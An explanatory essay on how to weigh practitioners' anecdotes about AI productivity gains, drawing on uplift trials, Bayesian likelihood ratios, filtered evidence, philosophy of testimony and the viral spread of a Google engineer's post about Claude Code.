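# How much weight to give practitioners' reports of AI capability gains

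## What practitioner reports are and what they can show

A practitioner report, also called an anecdote, is a first-hand account by someone who uses AI in their own work. It describes what the system did or how much it helped. Programmers, security researchers and scientists post these accounts on blogs and social media or share them with colleagues. Forecasters, managers and officials use them as evidence of what AI systems can now do.

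Here is an invented one. An engineer writes: "On Tuesday I gave the agent our billing migration, which I had down as a month of work. It finished by evening. Nothing could have done this a year ago." (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, editing files and running programs as it goes.) A reader who trusts the engineer will probably come away believing five things:

- The agent finished the migration. This is an existence claim: an AI system has done a certain thing at least once.
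- It would finish the next one too. This is a frequency claim: the system succeeds at a kind of task in a certain share of attempts.
- It saved a month. This is a size-of-gain claim: people work faster or better with AI by a certain amount.
- The saving came from the AI. This is a causal claim.
- AI systems are getting better at such work. This is a trend claim.

The engineer observed one event on one Tuesday. Everything else is inference, and any conclusion about the next migration is the reader's, because the post doesn't mention it. The question for any practitioner report is which of these claims it supports, and how strongly.

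### What would show each claim to be false

An existence claim is the easiest to establish because one genuine case proves it, no matter how many attempts fail elsewhere. To refute the engineer's claim, someone would have to show that the migrated system doesn't work or that a colleague did the hard part.

A report that an agent "finished" a task can still leave open how much help it had and how well the result works. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review into the App Store. Apple approved the app, but its sound switch did nothing. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. It is therefore true that the agent got an app into the store but false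 that it did so without help, and whether the app was good depends on how much the faulty switch matters.

A frequency claim needs a denominator, which is the total number of attempts, including failures. The engineer reports one success but not the number of attempts. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when the chance of success is low, a single success may tell us something about feasibility but little about a typical attempt. Only a count can refute a frequency claim. For example, someone could pick twenty migrations before anybody knows how they will turn out, run the agent on every one, and compare the share of successes with the share people had expected.

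Claims about the size of a gain are uncertain from the start, because the month in the engineer's post is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and nobody did it that way. The claim is false if a comparable engineer without AI would have needed a week. Memory and impression do not settle this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had added 19%.

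The size of a reported gain can also depend heavily on what is measured. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a single study typically uses five. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which draws on data from more than 100,000 developers, estimates that successive AI coding tools cumulatively led to 180% more "commits" (saved changes to code) but only 50% more projects. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, suggest one reason for such gaps. In their records from 718 firms, coding sped up, but work then piled up at code review, where colleagues took longer and sent more of it back. An engineer who reports working "ten times faster" may therefore be accurately describing how quickly they write code while overstating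 how much sooner the product is finished.

AI can increase a person's speed more than the value of their work. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the medians for the value of the work lay between 1.4 and 2 times. METR attributes the gap to people taking on tasks that AI has made quicker. For example, a researcher might use AI to build in an afternoon an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken far too long to be worth building. Such work is a gain, but hours saved are a poor measure of it because nobody would have spent those hours without AI. In *Where's the holistic AI productivity data?*, Rachel Andrew, who ran a small company for most of her career, reports that her successful uses of an agent include improvements to sets of content that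 would otherwise have been hard to justify working on at all.

Strictly, a claim about the size of a gain includes a claim about its cause, but it helps to separate the two because a reader can accept that the migration took a day and still doubt that the AI was the reason. The causal claim fails if the result would have been the same without the AI and with everything else unchanged. For example, the engineer may have spent three weeks planning the migration, or the company may have just tidied its billing records so that the agent could read them, after which an ordinary script could have done the job. Andrew describes a similar case, in which colleagues who never used to write documentation now write it for their AI tools, and the cleaner material has let her move more of her work into plain scripts that don't use AI.

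Finally, the trend claim compares the new system with an older one, which the engineer may never have given this task. The claim is false if last year's agent, with the same instructions and the same help, also finishes by evening. A fair test also has to account for the engineer's extra year of practice. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this by giving everyone the same job of speeding up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigning them either a newer or an older version of Anthropic's Claude. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to make the progress the others made in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times on that job.

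### Uplift, counterfactual and confidence interval

Uplift is the difference AI makes to what people achieve, compared with what they would have achieved without it or with an older system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word: researchers at the think tank RAND use it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute uses it for help to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The word also suggests a positive effect, but the effect can be zero or negative. What would have happened without the AI is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it directly, because an engineer who has done a migration with AI cannot do the same migration fresh without it.

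A small made-up case shows how researchers get around that. Suppose the engineer's company picks 40 similar jobs in advance and draws lots, so that engineers may use the agent on 20 of them and must do without it on the other 20. With the agent a job takes 6 hours on average, checking included. Without it, 8. The 20 jobs done without AI stand in for the counterfactual, and the change in time, by the formula that Becker and colleagues use, is

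(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1 = 6/8 − 1 = −25%.

This is also a speed-up of 1.33 times (8/6), and people describing AI gains switch between the two forms without saying so. Suppose one of the 20 agent jobs took one hour when the engineer had expected ten. Someone posting about that job would honestly report a tenfold gain, even though the average job at the company got a quarter shorter.

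Suppose also that the agent completed 12 of its 20 jobs without anyone having to redo the work. The success rate is 60%, but with only 20 jobs, luck will have affected it. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method that would capture the true rate at least 95 times in a hundred if researchers repeated the study many times. For 12 successes out of 20, the interval runs from about 36% to 81%, while for 1,200 out of 2,000 it runs from 58% to 62%. For one success in one attempt, the same method gives 2.5% to 100%, and even that range applies to an engineer who had promised beforehand to publish the result either way.

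In an experiment with software developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the working time of newly recruited participants by −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Because the interval includes zero, the result is compatible with a useful time saving, no effect or a modest slowdown.

### The other kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored automatically, that researchers give to AI systems. The number of tasks is known, and anyone with access can run them again. But benchmarks don't include people doing their everyday work, so scores don't measure uplift. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that scores can be too high, because developers can train towards such precise tasks, or too low, because a capable agent may fail when a "prove you are human" check blocks it.

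Surveys put the same questions to many people. They are cheap and can cover almost any kind of work, and according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), such self-reports are the most common evidence on developers' productivity. They record people's beliefs about how their own work would have gone without AI.

Usage data are the records that software keeps of who used an AI tool and what they produced. They show behaviour instead of opinion, often for thousands of people, but those people chose how much to use the tool. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) uses 43 weeks of records from 16,223 engineers at Microsoft. It compares each engineer with the same engineer in other weeks, at equal hours of coding, because heavy users might differ from light users in other ways and a week of heavy AI use might just be a week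 of hard work. This removes much of the problem, but the result still depends on the assumption that nothing else relevant varied along with AI use.

A natural experiment relies on an outside event instead of random assignment by the researcher. *Beyond Code* (2025) studies developers who suddenly lost access to a language model. People choose when to adopt a tool, and the keen ones adopt it first. A sudden loss affects keen and reluctant users on the same day, so the change in their output is better evidence of the tool's effect.

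In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI. Becker and colleagues had 16 developers list 246 real jobs from their own software projects, and in effect tossed a coin for nearly every one. They fixed the list before the toss because developers with AI might otherwise have split their work into smaller pieces and appeared to finish more of it. Chance assignment makes a trial the strongest of these methods for showing what effect AI had, but only for the people, tasks and AI system in that trial.

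Investigators can also combine several of these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on performance data, computing and staffing figures, employee surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It separately and more tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This causal claim therefore deserved less confidence than the trend claim, though both came from the same investigators and concerned the same company. Outsiders cannot check either claim very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

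### What is not a practitioner report

Readers easily mistake several other kinds of account for practitioner reports because they circulate in much the same form. One is the staged demonstration, in which someone picks a task to show what a system can do. For example, a researcher at Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) at a cost of about $20,000. The engineer's migration, by contrast, was work that the company needed anyway. Demonstrations are often better documented than blog posts, but Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published one lacked something important: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or an account of the cost. Some projects are both demonstrations and practical work. When Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser,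 it was showing its product at work and also doing a real repair job.

A company case study is an account of a customer's experience, produced for a vendor that sells an AI system or a service built on one. The vendor chooses which customer to feature after the outcome is known, and leaves out customers whose projects failed.

A survey answer is first-hand, like a practitioner report, but it is a reply to a question. The researcher can reach people who had nothing remarkable to tell and would never have posted. This brings in only some of the missing unremarkable cases, since many of the people contacted may not reply. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded. Someone who has to fill in a box for "how many times faster" may also give a number they had never thought about before.

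### Why reports matter all the same

The drawback of waiting for trials is that they take a long time, whereas an engineer can post about a new system on the day it comes out. When METR compared surveys with experiments in May 2026, most of the relevant experimental data dated from 2024 or earlier, before agents could do much on their own. Such experiments have also become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign made partly because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI.

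Benchmarks are quicker than trials but narrow. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most of them use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check, whereas in a real workplace the task may be unclear, the goal may change partway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. A billing migration involves all three problems to some degree. For such work, especially projects that last weeks, a practitioner's account may be the only evidence available.

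Reports can also pick up a real change that a company's own tests missed. In early 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for about two months that its work had got worse. They were right, as Willison (2026) noted when Anthropic published its findings. The company found three faults in the software around the model, including a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning and made it forgetful. Another fault, an instruction to keep answers short, had shown no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing, but InfoQ (2026) reports that broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality. It is hard to say which fault users noticed, though forgetfulness is much easier to spot than a 3% drop. Users also could not have found the cause themselves, since the models were not at fault. The episode shows that widespread complaints about a decline can be right, but estimating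 how often they are right would require counting the times when users complained and nothing had changed.

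## How far one report should change a belief

Complaints that a tool has got worse are good evidence only if users complain less when nothing has changed. Praise works the same way, and Bayes' rule puts the comparison into numbers. The rule is a theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then

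odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 10 turns odds of 0.25 into 2.5, a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it leaves everyone's belief unchanged. The economist Paul Milgrom calls such evidence neutral news in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

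### One report from 100,000 users

Suppose 100,000 people use a coding agent, and a reader wants to know whether it is modest or strong. Each user's monthly chance of a success striking enough to post about is 1 in 10,000 if the agent is modest and 1 in 1,000 if it is strong. The reader initially thinks the agent is 20% likely to be strong. For now, assume that everyone who has a striking success posts about it and that every post is true.

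A modest agent will then produce about 10 striking posts a month and a strong one about 100. The chance that at least one appears is 99.995% if the agent is modest and almost 100% if it is strong. When the reader comes across one such post, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1.00005, and the reader should still think it 20% likely that the agent is strong. Even if every word of the post is accurate, it gives almost no evidence about the agent's strength.

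Now suppose the reader had picked one user at random before the month began, and that user reports the success. The chance of this was 1 in 1,000 with a strong agent and 1 in 10,000 with a modest one. The ratio is 10, so the reader's belief should rise to about 71%. The two posts could be identical and still justify different beliefs, because they differ in how many people could have written the one the reader saw.

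Most readers are somewhere in between, because they would have heard about a success from some users but not from others:

| Users whose success the reader would have heard about | Chance of at least one report if modest | Chance if strong | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the agent is strong, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 | 62% |
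| 10,000 | 63% | 99.995% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | about 100% | 1.0 | 20% |

A story from a colleague therefore deserves more weight than the same story from an equally honest stranger on social media. Even in a company with a thousand users, a report is decent evidence. A report loses most of its value as evidence between 1,000 and 10,000 users, because over that range even a modest agent becomes likely to produce a striking story.

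A single user picked at random will almost certainly have nothing to report, and that result would lower the reader's belief in a strong agent only from 20% to 19.99%. A researcher would do better to pick 5,000 users beforehand and ask them all. On average, a modest agent would produce about 0.5 successes among them, and a strong agent would produce five. If five users report a success, the ratio is about 1,100 and the question is more or less settled. If exactly one does, the ratio is 0.11 and belief in a strong agent should fall to about 3%, because one success is about what we would expect from a modest agent and well below what we would expect from a strong one.

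The same applies to striking failures. With 100,000 users, somebody's agent will delete the wrong folder, and a screenshot won't show whether that happens to one user in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

### More reports without more progress

If one post is weak evidence, it is tempting to count posts instead. The number we should expect in a month is

users × chance of a striking success per user × share of successes that users post about.

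Suppose the agent is modest and has 100,000 users in January. Ten of them have a striking success, and one in five of those posts about it, which makes two posts. By December the agent has 500,000 users, 50 of whom have a striking success. Posting about AI has become fashionable, so two in five of them post, which makes 20 posts. The agent hasn't changed, but there are ten times as many stories, just as there would be if a strong agent had replaced it. Anyone following the subject will feel that something big happened during the year.

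To get the success rate per user from the number of posts, the reader has to divide by the number of users and by the share of successes that people post about. Companies sometimes publish user numbers, but hardly anybody knows that share or whether it has changed. The success rate per user can also rise without any change in the software, because people who try more jobs each month have more chances at a striking success.

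### Fabrication and honest error

So far every post has been true. When someone claims to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume, in *Of Miracles*, an essay of 1748, asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the witness should "deceive or be deceived". Both possibilities fit into the likelihood ratio. Let *s* be the chance that a randomly chosen user has a striking success and posts about it, and let *f* be the chance that the user posts about a success that never happened. *f* is the chance of fabrication plus the chance of honest error. For a user picked beforehand,

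likelihood ratio = (*s* if strong + *f*) ÷ (*s* if modest + *f*).

With *f* at zero, the ratio is 10, as before. If one user in 1,000 posts a false success each month, the ratio becomes 0.002 ÷ 0.0011, or about 1.8, and the report raises the reader's belief only to 31%. Most of the users who post false successes could be honest, like an engineer who announces that a migration is done before noticing that the agent dropped a tenth of the invoices.

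These people are reliable by ordinary standards, since 999 in 1,000 of them post nothing false all month. But real successes are at least as rare as false reports. If the agent is modest, false reports outnumber true ones by ten to one, and if it is strong, the two are equally common. Hume's rule was to accept testimony for a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. The same comparison applies to events that are merely unusual, so the rarer the reported event, the lower the error rate has to be before we should believe that it happened.

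Checking helps by lowering *f*. If someone examines every reported success and catches 95% of the false ones, *f* falls to 1 in 20,000, which raises the ratio to 7 and the reader's belief to 64%.

Checking matters even more for an existence claim, such as the claim that the agent can do this kind of migration at all. With 100,000 users and the same error rate, about 100 people a month will report a success even if the agent can't do it. An unchecked post found among so many users is therefore weak evidence that the agent has succeeded even once. But suppose an outsider compares the migrated system with the old records, finds every invoice correct, and has a complete log showing that the agent did the work. That evidence would be very hard to obtain if the claim were false, so the likelihood ratio is enormous and the number of users no longer matters. If the result was also far beyond what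 anyone could do without AI, the same check may largely settle the causal claim without a trial.

Checking the report doesn't make it better evidence of how often the agent succeeds. Among 100,000 users, we should expect at least one success that passes the check whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so the likelihood ratio between those rates is still about 1. A reader can therefore be certain that an agent did something once and have little idea whether it would do it again. The report does rule out a success rate of zero, though the rate could still be tiny.

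### Reports that copy one another

Two independent reports are much stronger evidence than one, because their likelihood ratios multiply. If the reader picks two users beforehand and both have a striking success, the combined ratio is 10 × 10 = 100 (assuming again that nobody posts falsely), and belief in a strong agent rises from 20% to 96%. Two reports are independent if, for an agent of a given strength, one user's report doesn't make the other's more likely.

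Even a small chance of copying makes the second report much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the second user, having read the first post, repeats much the same story without having had a success. The chance of a second report is then about 1.1% if the agent is strong and 1.01% if it is modest. The ratio between these is 1.09 instead of 10, so the two reports together raise the reader's belief to 73%, barely above its level after the first report. A 1% chance of copying has this much effect because it is ten times the chance of a real success, even with a strong agent.

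Hume complains that two young people of equal standing in a village can't see each other twice before the whole neighbourhood says they are getting married. The rumour spreads because people enjoy telling interesting news and being first with it. A visitor who hears about the engagement from thirty neighbours may have thirty reports based on one observation, of two people out walking.

Reports can also depend on each other when nobody has copied anything. Two engineers at different companies might both test their migrations with the same popular program, which doesn't detect missing invoices. If both migrations lose invoices, both engineers will miss the error, even though they are honest and have never heard of each other. A second report adds the most evidence when its author used a different method of checking or had reason to expect the opposite result.

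### Filtered evidence

Evidence is filtered when somebody chooses which true facts to pass on. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a simple example. A coin lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely to begin with. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin prefers heads, bringing them to 8 to 1 in favour. If the speaker reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against. The speaker tells the truth in both cases, so the listener can't tell which way the report points without a guess at the speaker's rule for choosing what to report.

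An engineer's post has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent can complete either 5% or 50% of a company's hard jobs, and we want to know which. If an engineer promises to publish the result of one job, tries it and reports a success, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of the better agent. If the engineer instead tries 20 jobs and posts only if something works, they will have a success to report 64% of the time with the worse agent and almost always with the better one, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. One person can do this filtering within a month of work, so the problem remains even if the agent has few users.

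Readers can use Milgrom's model of a salesman to think about what the engineer left out. The salesman has several facts about a product and may withhold any of them but cannot lie. If the buyer knows how many facts there are, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters. He can always disclose everything, so he never gives a partial report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full facts would. A buyer who understands the salesman's habits also forms opinions that are right on average, so partial reports can leave some opinions too high only if they leave others too low. Since the salesman never allows the low ones, he gains nothing by concealing facts. The result depends on the buyer being very suspicious and assuming that anything missing is as bad as it could be.

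Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he shows. This is a good way to read a post headed "three things the agent did for me this year" from someone who uses the agent every day.

But the full-disclosure result assumes that the reader knows how many results there are to disclose. With most practitioner reports, the reader doesn't know how many jobs the engineer tried, and so can't tell whether any are missing. Milgrom mentions this case, in which the buyer cannot verify the number of facts, as a promising one to study, but doesn't analyze it. His result also assumes that disclosure takes no effort and carries no risk, whereas writing up a failed migration takes an evening and may annoy the engineer's employer. A reader who sees one posted success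 therefore can't conclude that the engineer is hiding nineteen failures, or that there were none.

How much silence should change a belief depends on how likely people were to speak. Suppose the reader knows 1,000 users of the agent who would certainly post about a striking success, and none does so for a month. The chance of this silence is 90% if the agent is modest and 37% if it is strong, a ratio of 0.41, so belief in a strong agent should fall from 20% to 9%. If only one in ten of them would post about a success, the ratio is 0.91 and belief should fall only to 18.6%. Silence is therefore the strongest evidence when it comes from enthusiasts who post about everything. In the discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky makes a related point about a one-sided arguer. Each new argument should raise the listener's belief a little, and the belief should drop sharply when the arguer stops, because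 the listener then knows that there are no more arguments.

None of this justifies ignoring reports. Yudkowsky warns that people can object "that argument was filtered" to any evidence they dislike. He also distinguishes a person's conclusion from the facts offered for it. His earlier essay *The Bottom Line* compares a curious person who studies two boxes to work out which one probably holds a diamond with an arguer hired by one box's owner. The curious person's conclusion depends on the boxes, while the arguer's depends only on which owner paid more. But if the arguer points out a real mark that is more common on boxes with diamonds, the mark is still evidence. Likewise, a reader can disregard an enthusiast's verdict that "everything has changed" and still take the log of the migration seriously.

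Yudkowsky thinks that hearing advocates for opposing sides, as a court does, works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when a question has two possible answers, but less well when it has many sides. Reports about AI are also selective in a way that hearing both sides doesn't fix. Enthusiasts post impressive successes and sceptics post bad mistakes, but neither has much reason to post about a job on which the agent saved twenty minutes. Reading both gives a better idea of the extremes but still leaves out most of the occasions on which people used AI.

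### Trust in an expert with a new tool

The formula for false reports needs a value for *f*, and a reader may wonder where to get one. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether we need such an estimate before believing what people tell us.

Hume thought that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts, and that how far we should trust them varies with the kind of report. He was suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, have a stake in what they claim, or insist on it too forcefully. Philosophers now call this position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes a global version, which requires evidence that people are generally reliable, from a local one, which requires evidence that this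 speaker is reliable on this occasion.

The local version suits practitioner reports better, since the same person can be reliable about one thing and unreliable about another. Engineers are usually right about whether a program runs but much less reliable about how much time they saved. Some developers, for example, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A follower of Hume would therefore more readily believe that the migration finished by evening than that AI saved a month.

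A new tool has no record of reports to consult, a difficulty Hume illustrates with an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly" and was right to ask for very strong testimony, since nothing in his experience resembled frost. Water doesn't thicken gradually as it cools, so nobody could have predicted ice from a lifetime in a warm country. But Hume also notes that the prince had never seen water in a Russian winter and so couldn't be sure what would happen there. Experience with last year's agent has the same limitation. It justifies asking for more evidence when somebody reports a sudden improvement, but it is not evidence about how this year's agent behaves. The prince was wrong even though he reasoned well, so anyone who adopts his standard should expect to accept some real changes late.

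*David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* (Faulkner, 1998) offers a less strict reading of Hume, in which observing reports and facts together teaches us about human nature, and that knowledge justifies our trust. This would help us judge engineers' reports about a new tool. We may know nothing about the tool, but we may know a good deal about engineers, including when they check their work and how embarrassed they would be if colleagues found a report was wrong.

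The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, by contrast, held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, with some sense of when not to. A listener may therefore believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. C. A. J. Coady, a modern defender of default trust, argues that nobody could assemble the record that Hume's view seems to require. To check what Alice says I may have to rely on Bill, and to check Bill I need Carly, and no one has time to confirm much of history or medicine in person. He also argues that people could not communicate at all unless many of their beliefs were true. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* replies that Coady's interpretation of Hume is inadequate and that Hume's account is better. Coady's worry about checking still applies here, because a manager who can't carry out a database migration depends on other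 people's word for almost everything that might count as a track record, including published studies.

The usual objection to default trust is that it makes us gullible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, whom we have no particular reason to believe or doubt. Much of what people read about AI comes from roughly that kind of source. Reductionism also has awkward cases. A traveller in a strange city seems entitled to believe a passer-by's directions to the hotel, despite knowing nothing about them. Some philosophers therefore combine the two views and hold that a listener needs some reason for trust, but that a fairly weak one is enough if the speaker is in fact reliable.

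For AI reports, the dispute between Hume's followers and those of Reid and Coady makes only a limited difference. It concerns whether to believe the engineer that the agent finished the migration, and even complete trust on that point should not change a belief about how often agents finish such work. Both sides also have to count it as a reason for doubt when the reported success is rarer than honest mistakes about such successes. They disagree mainly about everyday claims from a competent stranger about an unfamiliar tool. Default trust seems the better policy there, provided that the speaker could easily see what they are reporting and would probably have got it right.

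Expertise makes a speaker more reliable, but only within their field. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word should replace a layperson's own reasons, while critics such as Jennifer Lackey treat it as one strong reason to weigh along with the others. On either account, a database specialist deserves great deference about whether the migrated records are correct. But after one evening with an agent released that week, the same specialist has seen it attempt only one job, and so has very little more evidence than anyone else about how often it succeeds at such jobs.

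## How impressive results are noticed and passed on

In January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posted on X about what an AI agent had done for her in about an hour, and millions of people saw the post. Dogan is responsible for the interface that lets programmers build on Google's Gemini models, but the agent was Claude Code, made by Google's competitor Anthropic. For a report like hers to spread, somebody has to try the tool, pick a result worth writing up and attract attention with it. Journalists and officials may then repeat it. Some reports drop out at each stage, and the rest lose some of their context.

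### Who tries a tool and what they write up

According to The Applied AI Observer's *Claude Code Goes Viral* (2026), interest in Claude Code surged that winter partly because Anthropic doubled its usage limits over the holidays and partly because developers were showing each other impressive results. PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026) reports that Dogan ran her own test in her time off. She couldn't share Google's confidential details, so she asked Claude Code for a simplified version of a kind of system she knew well. Other people trying the tool that week probably chose similar projects, because a holiday suits new, self-contained work that nobody depends on yet. An agent also has fewer ways to go wrong on such projects, since it can't break existing code or disrupt users.

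People then choose which result to write up and how to describe it. Meiklejohn (2026), in *I Built a Social App in a Week with Claude Code*, is unusually open about how a success came about. Only 2 of his 27 sessions with the agent fully achieved his goal, yet after six days he had an app that people were using. The title is accurate, but the agent's success rate is 1 in 1 or 2 in 27 depending on whether the reader counts projects or sessions. The sessions that worked had one known thing to do, while the ones that failed were mostly open-ended, such as debugging something visual when the agent couldn't check its own work. Readers who see only the title may think they are doing something wrong when their own sessions go badly.

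### The post about a year's work in an hour

Dogan wrote that Google had been trying since the previous year to build "distributed agent orchestrators", systems that coordinate several AI agents, and that there were various options and not everyone agreed. She then described the problem to Claude Code, which she said had produced "what we built last year in an hour".

Dogan named something her team had built during the year but did not say how much work went into it. Many readers took her post to mean that Claude Code had done a year's work in an hour. A team can spend most of a year choosing between designs and only a few weeks writing the one it prefers, and Dogan mentioned the disagreements in the same post.

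She soon added qualifications, and Willison (2026) quotes several of them alongside the original. She said the result wasn't perfect and she was still working on it. Her description was three paragraphs long and contained no real details of Google's system. She was building "a toy version" on top of some existing ideas to evaluate the tool. She also advised sceptics to try an agent in a field where they were experts, so that they could judge its output.

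On 4 January the engineer wrote a longer clarification, which The Decoder added to its article, *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour...* (2026). She explained that Google had built several versions of the system over the past year, with no clear winner. Given "the best ideas that survived", a coding agent could produce a decent toy version in about an hour. The result wasn't fit for production use, but it was a useful starting point and better than she had expected. She wrote that it takes years to learn which ideas work in real products, but once you know, "building isn't that hard anymore".

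The clarification greatly reduces the implied speedup. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so anyone who takes "a year's work in an hour" literally will infer a speedup of at least 2,000 times. The fair comparison is with the time Dogan would have needed to write the same toy by hand, already knowing everything she had learned that year. She didn't say how long that would have taken. If it was a 40-hour week, the agent was 40 times as fast, which would still be remarkable. If it was two eight-hour days, the agent was 16 times as fast. Another developer, whom PPC Land quotes, rebuilt a system in a couple of hours, but said this was possible "only because I worked on it for 3 years".

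Dogan's statements also leave it unclear who supplied the design. The clarification describes an agent prompted with the best surviving ideas. In another reply that day, she said she knew the ideal pattern but that Claude Code "was able to come up with it without instructions". Both statements can be true, for instance if her three-paragraph prompt hinted at the pattern without naming it. Settling the question would require seeing the prompt.

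### What the press repeated

PPC Land reports that the first post had 5.4 million views within hours, and The Applied AI Observer puts the total at seven million by 11 January. Neither gives a view count for the clarification. But some of the press coverage appeared after Dogan's clarification, so it shows which parts of the story lasted.

The Decoder covered the story better than most. Its article of 3 January mentioned the short prompt and the simplified version, and the next day it put Dogan's clarification at the top. However, the headline still credits Claude Code with building in one hour what her team "spent a year on". Storyboard18's *One year of Google's work done in an hour by Claude Code* (2026), published on 5 January, mentioned the simplified version only in the body text. Rahul M (2026), in *'This Isn't Funny'*, wrote that the team had been grappling with the task "for over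 a year". Dogan had written "since last year" in the first days of January, which could mean much less than a year.

Storyboard18 and PPC Land also date Google's work to 2024, a year too early for a post written in January 2026. Two journalists who had each read the post carefully would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so the articles probably share a source.

Other people drew wider conclusions. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied that AI "cuts through bureaucracy", since it will produce a first version while a big organisation is paralysed by indecision. This is a fair reading of the post, but a first version doesn't settle the disagreement, and Dogan pointed out that it is hard to build infrastructure for the many different uses in a large company. The Applied AI Observer explained that the result was a toy, then suggested that similar changes were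 probably coming to marketing, research and education. Within nine days, one person's test of a toy program was being used as evidence about office work in general. An official who first reads the story at this point may not know what an orchestrator is, and so can't judge how much it matters that this one was a toy.

Sceptics also left out context. In *The Influentists*, Carette (2026) says that Dogan guided the agent with ideas from months of earlier work, but omits her statement that it found the right pattern without instructions. Carette describes the episode as "hype first and context later" and as part of a trend in which people with large audiences word their claims vaguely enough to retreat later. The charge of deliberate vagueness is weak in Dogan's case, because she called the result imperfect and a toy almost immediately. The complaint that such posts rarely come with code or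 a method is much stronger, because nobody can repeat the test without them.

### What people choose to share

Dogan's job helped make her post credible, because she understood the subject and was praising a rival of her employer. The same facts made the post surprising, and people are more likely to share surprising posts.

The best-known evidence on this comes from Berger and Milkman's *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2011). They recorded all 6,956 articles on the New York Times home page over three months in 2008 and noted which 20% made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. They therefore knew what readers could have shared as well as what they did share, which we don't know for posts on AI. Human raters scored a random sample of 2,566 articles for awe, anger, surprise and other qualities, and the analysis controlled for how prominently the newspaper had displayed each one.

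An article one standard deviation above average in awe was about 30% more likely to make the list. The increase was 34% for anger and 14% for surprise. On a base of 20%, a 30% increase raises the chance to about 26%. These effects are moderate, but they can add up when a story is passed on many times. Overall, positive articles made the list more often than negative ones. The articles that raters found most awe-inspiring included "Rare Treatment Is Reported to Cure AIDS Patient", a report of a single case.

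Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, studied about 126,000 Twitter retweet chains from 2006 to 2017, all spreading claims that fact-checkers had investigated. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than truths, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Fact-checkers might have picked unusual rumours, so three students separately checked a second sample that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical.

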